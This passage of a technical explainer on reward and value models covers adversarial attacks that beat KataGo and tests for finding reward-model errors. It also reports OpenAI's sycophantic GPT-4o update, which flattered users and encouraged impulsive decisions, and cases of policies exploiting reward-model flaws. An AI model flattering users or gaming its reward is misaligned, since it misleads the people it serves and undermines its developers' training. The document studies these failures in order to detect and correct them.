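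Search can correct the value head only by reaching positions that the network evaluates correctly, and these may come just before the capture. With ten plausible moves at each turn, there are 1,000 lines of three moves but 100 million lines of eight. The adversary also learned to set longer traps. In the games it won against KataGo searching with ten million visits, the capture came an average of 8.4 moves after KataGo's last chance to save the game. For an earlier adversary facing much less search, the average was 6.4.

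The value head probably contributes most to the problem. If its estimates were correct, the search would need to look only one move ahead to find a good defence, as long as the policy head gave that defence some probability. But nobody tested this by correcting one head at a time. The falling win rates in the table also don't show exactly how much search improves KataGo's judgment. The adversary planned its moves as if KataGo used no search, so its predictions became less accurate as KataGo searched more.

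A policy's habits can also protect it from errors in its value estimates. As the adversary got better at beating the latest KataGo, it became worse at beating a much earlier and weaker version. Pelrine's team studied the games and suggested that the early version was no better at recognizing when a group was in danger, but made more unnecessary defensive moves when it was ahead, some of which happened to save the group.

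### Attempts to repair KataGo

In December 2022, Wu began starting 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games from positions with these rings, and the share later rose to a few tenths of a percent. By May 2023, the original adversary lost all 50 test games against KataGo with 32 visits. But after more training, the adversary won 47% of games against the same network with 4,096 visits.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, attacked later versions of KataGo and tested two other defences. One defence alternated between training KataGo against the latest adversary and training the adversary against the improved KataGo, for nine rounds. The other replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which mainly combines information from neighbouring points, with a vision transformer, which can relate any two points on the board directly. New attacks beat all of these programs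 in a large share of games:

| Program under attack | Visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences worked well against attacks that KataGo had already trained on. In the nine-round experiment, each new version of KataGo soon won more than 95% of its games against the previous adversary. But the next adversary could usually win by changing the size of the ring or the stones inside it, differences that hardly matter to a human player. Training the final adversary took only 26% as much computation as training the version of KataGo it beat.

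Training against attacks made new ones harder to find. Tseng and colleagues trained another adversary against the final version of KataGo without using the adversaries from earlier rounds. It won 81% of games when KataGo used 512 visits per move, but only 4% at 4,096 visits. Against the original KataGo, an attack that worked at low visit counts soon worked at high ones too.

The December 2023 version of KataGo also had a weakness unrelated to rings. It would give away two stones as if it could capture one back, even though a rule against repeating earlier positions made the recapture illegal. An attack exploiting this won 91% of games against KataGo at 512 visits but worked less well when KataGo searched more.

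Wu says in the Go Magic interview that KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the ring positions it used to get wrong, but he still considers the problem unsolved. There are too many combinations of ring size, surrounding groups and empty points to cover them all in training. An opponent can steer the game towards the few positions that KataGo still misjudges, so KataGo can lose often even if its value head has a low average error.

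The cause is still uncertain. Wu suggested that a convolutional network learns a local method for judging a group's safety that fails on large rings. For example, a network that adds up a group's adjacent empty points by passing counts from stone to stone could count the same points several times around a loop. But the vision transformer also loses, so convolution isn't the only possible cause. Tseng and colleagues therefore suspect self-play, where the program faces only an opponent with the same strengths and blind spots.

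Another experiment suggests that self-play isn't necessary for the error. Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, trained two networks on a million games between strong human players and tested both on 24 games from the KataGo attack. The estimated chance that the attack would succeed was 70.4% for a convolutional network and 23.9% for one that also had transformer layers. Their mean squared errors on ring positions were 2.58 and 1.07, respectively. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, as in AlphaZero, a network that gave every position a value of 0 would have an error of 1, so even the better network judged these positions poorly.

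Large vulnerable rings are rare in both ordinary human games and self-play, so a shortage of examples could explain the error. The KataGo project released its first official version with transformer models in July 2026 and planned to use them for self-play. These models are stronger than earlier ones, but the experiment by Tseng and colleagues suggests that changing the architecture won't by itself remove the weakness.

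### The GPT-4o update that flattered users

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT, that the company finished releasing on April 25, 2025. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing it on April 28.

GPT-4o's training combined several rewards for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the influence of its main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also says user feedback can favour agreeable answers.

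Suppose a flattering answer scores 0.4 on the main reward and 0.9 on user feedback, while a frank answer scores 0.7 and 0.5. If user feedback makes up 20% of the total reward, the frank answer has the higher total, 0.66 to 0.50, and training favors it. Raising that share to 60% makes training favor the flattering answer, 0.70 to 0.58, even though the individual scores are the same.

OpenAI's checks before release missed the problem. The new model did well on the standard behaviour tests, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. Users in a small trial seemed to like the model. Some expert testers thought its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the other results were positive.

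The user trial measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other things, so it was not an independent check on the new reward. If users give flattery a thumbs-up, that preference can make a model more flattering in training and also make it look better in the trial. The gold reward models in overoptimization experiments have a similar weakness when they share errors with the proxy.

It is clear from the timing that the update made GPT-4o more sycophantic, but much less clear which part of the update was responsible. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, and each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and says only that the changes may together have contributed to the problem. An earlier OpenAI statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

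OpenAI's account doesn't compare the reward scores of sycophantic and frank answers. According to the theory of KL-penalized training, that comparison would help show whether the reward favoured sycophancy. Training the same model with and without the new reward would be a better test.

It is also debatable whether the new reward contained an error in the narrow sense. A thumbs-up may accurately record that a user liked an answer. If so, the mistake was to treat that as evidence that the answer was good for the user.

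OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy to its release process and allow concerns about a model's behaviour to block a release, even when user trials look good.

### A reward that favoured goblins

OpenAI had much better evidence about the reward in a later case, described in its *Where the goblins came from* (2026). Its models had developed a habit of mentioning goblins, gremlins and other creatures in metaphors. After the release of GPT-5.1, "goblin" became 175% more common in ChatGPT's answers and "gremlin" 52% more common. The habit grew stronger with GPT-5.4.

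A personality setting called "Nerdy", with instructions to be playful and enthusiastic, produced only 2.5% of ChatGPT's answers but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. That is about 78 times as many mentions per answer as in the rest of ChatGPT. This alone does not show that a reward was responsible, because the instructions themselves called for playful language.

OpenAI then compared answers produced during training that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same tasks that did not. The reward for the Nerdy personality tended to score the answers with these words higher in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit. But those answers may also have been more playful in other ways, so the comparison does not show how much the words themselves raised the score. A more precise test would replace only the word and score the answer again.

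The habit also spread to answers without the Nerdy instructions, even though the reward applied only when those instructions were present. During training, mentions of goblins and gremlins grew by nearly the same proportion with and without the instructions. OpenAI concludes that the habit transferred from one setting to the other. This is plausible because the same network produces both kinds of answer, but OpenAI does not report a comparison run without the Nerdy reward.

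OpenAI also describes how the habit can pass from one model to the next. Developers sometimes use a model's answers as examples for later training. If a reward has made goblins more common in those answers, the next model learns to mention them more often too, even if the reward is no longer in use. OpenAI found many examples containing goblins and gremlins in GPT-5.5's training data. That model never had the Nerdy setting after its release, but it used these words more often than GPT-5.4.

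OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, and one version of GPT-5.4 mentioned the creatures less often afterward. The company also removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. However, GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, so the company added an instruction to its coding tool, Codex, to suppress mentions of the creatures.

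## Tests for finding where a value model is wrong

Running the policy many times from the same state is a reliable way to check a critic, but it takes a lot of compute. For a reward model, there is often no true reward to compare with. Several easier tests measure something related to the error, but each can give a good result for a value model that makes the policy worse.

### Bellman error

The Bellman error is the critic's estimate for an action minus the sum of the reward and the discounted estimate for what comes next. Computing it takes one pass over recorded experience and no new runs. A critic with zero Bellman error for every action in every state is exactly right, so a small Bellman error seems like a sign of a good critic.

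Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues explain why it often isn't in *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?* (2022). Both sides of the equation contain the critic's own estimates, so their errors can cancel:

Bellman error now = value error now − γ × average value error at the next step

Two critics can have the same average Bellman error even when one has 100 times the value error of the other. Suppose a task never ends and γ is 0.99. If a critic overestimates every action's value by 100, its Bellman error is 100 − 0.99 × 100 = 1 everywhere. If another critic is off by only 1, too high or too low at random, its Bellman error has a size of 0.01 when consecutive value errors have the same sign and 1.99 when they don't, which averages 1. In general, an average Bellman error of 1 at this γ is compatible with an average value error of anything from about 0.5 to 100.

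For a greedy policy, the shifted critic is the better one, because a constant error doesn't change which action ranks highest. But the same cancellation of errors in the Bellman error can also hide a harmful mistake. If a critic overrates only the states that follow one bad action, each by 100, the Bellman error can stay at 1 or below everywhere even though the policy takes the bad action.

Missing data makes the problem worse. In the left-or-right example, suppose the dataset contains the step from s₀ to s₁ but nothing after it. With γ = 0.9, a critic that assigns 20 to s₁ and 18 to going left has zero Bellman error on this data, although the true values are 5 and 4.5. Infinitely many other wrong pairs also have zero error. A critic that assigns the correct 4.5 to going left but 20 to s₁ has a Bellman error of 13.5.

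Fujimoto and colleagues tested whether critics with lower Bellman error also have lower value error. They trained critics to evaluate expert policies for simulated robots, some by minimizing the Bellman error directly, some by ordinary bootstrapping, and some on the returns of complete runs. When the data was a million steps from the expert policy itself, the directly trained critics had the lowest Bellman error and those trained on returns had the highest, but the value errors did not follow this order. When the data came from a different policy, direct training produced critics with almost no Bellman error but large value errors.

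These experiments measured the accuracy of the critics, not the quality of policies trained on them. Evidence about policies comes from attempts to choose the best of several trained policies without running them. *Revisiting Bellman Errors for Offline Model Selection* (2023) acknowledges that Bellman errors computed from recorded steps have been poor predictors, but argues that a better estimate of the true Bellman error would be useful. Errors computed from recorded steps partly reflect chance. If a state leads equally often to states worth 10 and 0, a perfect critic values it at 5 but has an error of 5 on every recorded step.

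*When is Offline Policy Selection Sample Efficient for Reinforcement Learning?* (2023) finds that choosing a policy by Bellman error generally requires stricter conditions than estimating each policy's return from the data. The practical advantage of using Bellman error is that developers can tune the method with ordinary cross-validation on held-out data.

### Explained variance

Explained variance compares a critic's predictions with the returns that actually followed:

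explained variance = 1 − Var(G − V) / Var(G)

where G is the return and V is the critic's prediction. It is 0 for a critic that predicts the same value everywhere and negative for one whose errors vary more than the true values do. The calculation uses numbers that training already produces, so it costs almost nothing.

Even a perfect critic usually has an explained variance below 1, because it can't predict luck. Suppose a model solves half its problems 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time. The true values have a variance of 0.16, and luck adds 0.09, so a perfect critic has an explained variance of 0.16/0.25 = 0.64. If the critic's errors have a standard deviation of 0.4, their variance is also 0.16 and the explained variance falls to 0. If their standard deviation is 0.5, the explained variance is −0.36.

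In *EVPO*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026) compute the explained variance over a group of answers to each prompt and use its sign to decide whether to trust the critic. If the explained variance is positive, the baseline is the critic's predictions, as in PPO. Otherwise, the baseline is the group's average reward, as in GRPO. They prove that the resulting advantages have no more variance than the better of the two baselines would give.

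They also added random noise to a trained critic in FrozenLake, a small grid game, to test whether a noisy critic harms the policy. Performance fell steadily as the noise increased and collapsed at a standard deviation of 10, about 20 times the typical value. This is close to the controlled test that the studies of mathematics training lacked. Random noise in a baseline cancels on average, so the result suggests that variance alone can ruin training. It doesn't show what systematic errors of the same size would do.

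The table gives the best success rate each method reached during training, in percent. Sokoban is a puzzle about pushing boxes, and WebShop is a simulated online shop:

| Task | PPO | GRPO | EVPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | 31.4 | 15.6 | 60.4 |
| FrozenLake | 61.1 | 23.4 | 68.4 |
| WebShop | 25.2 | 14.3 | 30.3 |
| Mathematics | 37.3 | 37.9 | 41.6 |

PPO clearly beat GRPO on the three interactive tasks, which supports the view that critics help most when a task takes many steps. EVPO did best on all four tasks, but each score comes from only 32 test problems with 16 attempts each, so its smaller leads are uncertain. Much of EVPO's gain may come from the start of training. On Sokoban, the critic was a worse predictor than a constant for about the first 150 updates, and ignoring it for the first 50 also made the policy learn faster.

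The proof assumes that the true variances are known, but EVPO estimates them from a small group and can get the sign wrong. The choice of baseline also depends on the rewards of the answers being judged, so baseline errors are no longer guaranteed to cancel exactly.

Explained variance can't detect a constant error. Adding 10 to every prediction leaves it unchanged, although a baseline that is 10 too high makes the gradient much noisier unless the training code recentres the advantages. High explained variance across many different problems is also weak evidence that the values of individual steps are accurate, as Kazemnejad and colleagues found. Computing it within one prompt, as EVPO does, at least prevents a model from scoring well just by predicting which problems are hard.

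### Disagreement among several models

If several critics or reward models give very different scores to the same answer, some of them must be wrong. Measuring the spread needs no labels, but it requires training and running several models.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, trained 25 reward models for each task and model size, using five random seeds for each of five separately pretrained language models. The 25 models had nearly the same accuracy on held-out comparisons, with a standard deviation of at most 1.2 percentage points. But in both summarization and dialogue, when two models with different pretraining scored the same 16 answers, they gave their highest scores to different answers more than half the time.

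Disagreement between the reward models also grew as a policy was trained on one of them, especially with a weak KL penalty. Growing disagreement can therefore be a sign that the policy is moving to answers the reward models can't score reliably. It was a less useful sign when the models shared their pretraining, because they tended to overrate the same answers.

Bradley–Terry training doesn't fix the absolute level of the scores, so they can't be compared directly. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore added a small penalty to keep the sum of each pair's scores close to zero.

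No amount of preparation reveals an error that all the models share. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, split each model's error into a shared part c and an individual part u. If these are independent, then for J models

- variance of the average score's error = Var(c) + Var(u)/J
- expected disagreement = Var(u) × (J − 1)/J

Suppose the errors of four models have a shared component with variance 1 and individual components with variance 0.2 each. The average of the models has an error variance of 1.05, and their disagreement is 0.15. Four other models have no shared error and an individual error variance of 2. Their disagreement is ten times as large, at 1.5, but their average has less than half the error variance, at 0.5.

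Distinguishing a shared error from real quality requires evidence beyond the models' scores. If all four models rate an answer 2 points above average, the answer may be 2 points better than average, or it may be average and all four may overrate it by 2.

Shared errors seem to be common. Afrin and Shihab found that averaging four real reward models reduced the error only as much as averaging about 1.5 independent models would. But they measured the errors against another learned judge, and any noise in that judge looks the same as an error the four models share. Two possible judges also disagreed with each other, with a rank correlation between their scores of 0.42 on mathematics problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts.

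Disagreement within an ensemble can miss errors. Eisenstein and colleagues trained policies with an ensemble, but summaries still became too short when the reward was for factual accuracy and too wordy when it was for general quality. Chat assistants overused stock answer formats.

### Ranking accuracy on benchmarks

Developers usually judge a reward model by how often it scores a preferred answer above a rejected one. Once someone has collected the labelled answers, testing a new model takes only one pass over them.

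*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of 1,865 prompts in six areas, including factual accuracy, mathematics and safety. In five areas, the reward model has to pick the one good answer out of four, so random guessing is right 25% of the time. The sixth area uses questions with several equally good answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow, and checks that the model prefers all of them to wrong answers without strongly favouring one.

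To see whether the scores predict useful behaviour, the researchers used 113 reward models to choose the best of 16 answers on seven other benchmarks. The correlation between the reward models' benchmark scores and the quality of the chosen answers was 0.87.

The benchmark was much less informative about reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues used PPO to train an 8-billion-parameter model with each of 17 reward models. Very weak reward models gave worse policies, but those scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 gave about equally good ones. Some of the highest-scoring reward models gave much worse policies because they came from a different base model than the policy did. Performance also fell when the prompts used to train the reward model didn't match those used to train the policy. They conclude that high accuracy is necessary but not sufficient for good reinforcement learning.

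Best-of-N selection resembles the benchmark because in both, a reward model ranks answers from models it wasn't used to train. Reinforcement learning changes the answers being scored, and it depends on the size of the scores as well as their order. The PPO comparison may understate the differences between reward models, because it uses the best checkpoint from each setup and so leaves out any later decline.

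Other benchmarks can also correlate weakly with best-of-N results. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests whether reward models fit individual users' preferences, reports rank correlations of 0.26 with best-of-N results and 0.37 with PPO results. The two older benchmarks in its comparison had correlations of at most 0.14.

Models with nearly the same accuracy can have very different effects on the policies trained with them. In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B, two models that write out their reasoning before choosing an answer. The models' accuracies differed by at most 0.6 percentage points on three benchmarks. The researchers then trained the same 8-billion-parameter policy with each model. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but the policy kept improving with Qwen3-14B and collapsed with RRM-32B.

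Checking a reward model's reasons can reveal errors even when its choices are correct. In the paper's example, someone's presentation has gone badly, and a reward model correctly prefers the sympathetic reply, but only because it uses bullet points. A policy trained on such judgments could learn to add bullet points instead of sympathy. RRM-32B gave reasons that didn't match a reference explanation in 37–62% of its correct choices, compared with 20–40% for Qwen3-14B.

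Lai and colleagues propose a fidelity score, which counts a reward model's choice as correct only if the reason for it is also right. Across the reward models they used for training, the score's correlation with the policy's final performance was between 0.92 and 0.96 on the three benchmarks, compared with 0.22 to 0.38 for ordinary accuracy.

This contrast depends heavily on RRM-32B. For the other six reward models, the published scores give correlations of 0.81 to 0.92 for fidelity and 0.65 to 0.81 for accuracy. Fidelity still correlates more strongly, but six models are too few to show by how much. The test also needs a strong language model to write most of the reference reasons and compare them, and a good reward model may have a valid reason that is missing from the reference.

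Better evidence comes from training reward models to give the right reasons. Rewarding a 14-billion-parameter model only for correct choices raised its accuracy on one benchmark from 74.1% to 75.5%, but the share of correct choices with bad reasons also rose, from 40.0% to 46.9%. Rewarding it for good reasons as well lowered that share to 29.2%. The policy trained with this reward model averaged 61.7 on eight benchmarks, compared with 59.4 for the policy trained with the model rewarded only for correct choices.

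### Counting only the harmful ranking errors

Ranking accuracy counts all mistakes equally, but some reward errors do not harm policy-gradient training and may even help it. Shang and colleagues therefore developed a harm-aware accuracy, which counts an example as correct if each rejected answer scores below either the preferred answer or the average score of the policy's own answers.

Suppose the policy's answers score 0.5 on average, and the reward model gives a preferred answer 0.1 and a rejected one 0.3. Ordinary accuracy counts this as a mistake. The harm-aware version doesn't, because the rejected answer scores below average, so training will usually make it less common. If the rejected answer scored 0.7 instead, both would count it as a mistake.

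The metric requires sampling answers from the policy, which takes much less computation than training it. The result depends on the policy, so developers have to recompute the metric for each policy.

To test the metric, the researchers trained four language models with 1 to 3 billion parameters on each of 13 reward models, three times each. A separate reward model served as the true reward. Harm-aware accuracy usually predicted the gain in true reward better than ordinary accuracy. It also tended to be a better guide for choosing a reward model. But all the correlations were below 0.4, and some were negative. Giving less weight to answers the policy rarely produces didn't consistently help.

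The metric's definition still allows it to count an example as correct when the value model scores the preferred answer below average. If that answer is the best one available, the low score is harmful because training will suppress the answer. The metric also uses a fixed set of answers, so it can't detect a high score for a bad answer that the policy discovers later.

### Locating a particular fault

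Developers can find out what to fix in a value model by labeling the policy's failures by type and comparing their scores, as Luo and colleagues did for the robot reward model Robometer. They can't learn this from a single accuracy figure.

Even a value model's accuracy on the right type of failure can be a poor predictor of how much that failure grows with training. Across a set of simpler policies trained on Robometer, the measured growth in wrong-drawer failures had a correlation of only 0.10 with how well Robometer separated those failures from successes. It had a correlation of 0.80 with how far the failures' average score was above the average for all attempts, the comparison Luo and colleagues use as a check before training.

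Controlled edits to a value model's input can show why its scores are wrong. When Luo and colleagues changed the instruction to name the upper drawer, Robometer still gave higher scores to attempts that opened the middle one. Its scores reflected the instruction to open a drawer, but not which drawer the instruction named.

For text, *reWordBench* (2025) edits a prompt and its answers without changing their meaning, so a good reward model should rank the answers as before. It compares rankings because an edit that preserves meaning can still justify a lower score. For example, putting an answer in quotation marks makes its style slightly worse, but doing this to both answers shouldn't change which is better.

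Such tests take little compute, since they only require scoring each answer again after editing it. But someone has to choose the edits, and a change in score doesn't show that a policy would learn to exploit it.

Adversarial search looks for faults that nobody has yet identified. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) describes a search for answers that a reward model scores highly but human or AI judges consider bad. The search found such answers for three leading reward models. One gave high scores to answers that only repeated the prompt, and another to answers without punctuation. Ordinary overoptimization found such errors less reliably because it often produced good answers with minor quirks, such as too much formatting.

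The method in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (2025) looks for good answers that the reward model underrates by starting from a well-behaved language model and choosing tokens that lower the reward. It looks for overrated bad answers by starting from a model trained on reversed preferences and choosing tokens that raise the reward. Both searches also favor likely text, which helps keep the answers readable. The method assumes that the first model's answers are good and the second's are bad, so some apparent errors may be correct scores.

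A successful search proves that an error exists, but not that a policy would find it during normal training. If the search finds nothing, that is only weak evidence that no errors exist, as the repeated attacks on KataGo showed. Searching also takes much more computation than scoring a fixed benchmark, and people or other models have to judge the results.

### Looking inside a reward model

Developers can also inspect the calculations that produce a score. In a typical reward model, the score is a weighted sum of the numbers in the final layer. *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) uses this to split the score into the direct contribution of each component of the network.

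A component can make a large contribution to the score without the score depending on it. Nadaf copied a component's activity from one answer to another and measured how much the score changed. On about 695 pairs of answers per model, the rank correlation between contributions and measured effects was −0.26 for one reward model and −0.03 for another. One likely reason is that other parts of the network can compensate for a change. Developers therefore need to change a component to learn how it affects the score.

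Several methods use a sparse autoencoder to look for more interpretable units. This is a second network that describes a model's internal activity using a few features from a very large set. *SAFER* (2025) selects features that differ strongly between preferred and rejected answers, then asks GPT-4o which concern safety. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) builds the autoencoder into the reward model, so each score comes from a few features.

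*SteerRM* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compares paired answers to isolate the effects of style, finds the reward model's features that respond consistently to it, and suppresses them during scoring. Across six reward models, this raised accuracy by an average of 7.3 percentage points on the hard part of a benchmark, where the worse answer is often better presented. The reward models therefore relied on those features, but the test didn't involve training a policy.

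*BiasReducer* (2026) provides some of that missing evidence. Its method changes only the reward model's final weighted sum, so that the score depends less on attributes such as length. Language models trained with the edited reward models were less wordy and less sycophantic. But developers have to name the attributes in advance, so the method can't correct a fault they haven't thought of. Inspecting a reward model also requires access to its weights.

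| Test | What it computes | Cost | Evidence about the policy | Errors it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bellman error | Gap between an estimate and its one-step target | One pass over recorded data | Weak guide to which trained policy is best | Errors shared by neighbouring states, or hidden where the data stop |
| Explained variance | How much of the variation in returns the critic predicts | Almost none | Switching baselines by its sign beat PPO and GRPO on four tasks | Constant errors; poor ranking of individual steps |
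| Disagreement | Spread of several models' scores | Training and running several models | Grows as the policy moves away from its starting point | Errors that all the models share |
| Ranking accuracy | How often the preferred answer scores highest | One pass over labelled answers | Correlation of 0.87 with best-of-16 results, but weak for reinforcement learning | Errors on answers the policy learns later |
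| Fidelity score | Correct choices made for the right reason | Reference reasons and a strong model to compare them | Correlation of 0.92–0.96, from a handful of reward models | Mistakes in the reference reasons |
| Harm-aware accuracy | Ranking accuracy without errors that training should ignore | Labelled answers and samples from the policy | Usually better than ranking accuracy, but correlations below 0.4 | Low scores for the best answer |
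| Scores by type of failure | Average score of each kind of outcome | A few hundred labelled attempts | Correct in all nine robot studies | Faults nobody thought to label |
| Controlled edits | Change in score or ranking after a known edit | Scoring each answer again | Little direct evidence | Faults nobody thought to edit for |
| Adversarial search | Bad answers with high scores, or good ones with low scores | A search for each reward model, and judges | Proves that an error exists, not that training will find it | Errors the search doesn't reach |
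| Internal features | Which parts of the network affect the score | Access to the weights, and often a trained autoencoder | Editing known biases made trained models less wordy and sycophantic | Features nobody has identified |
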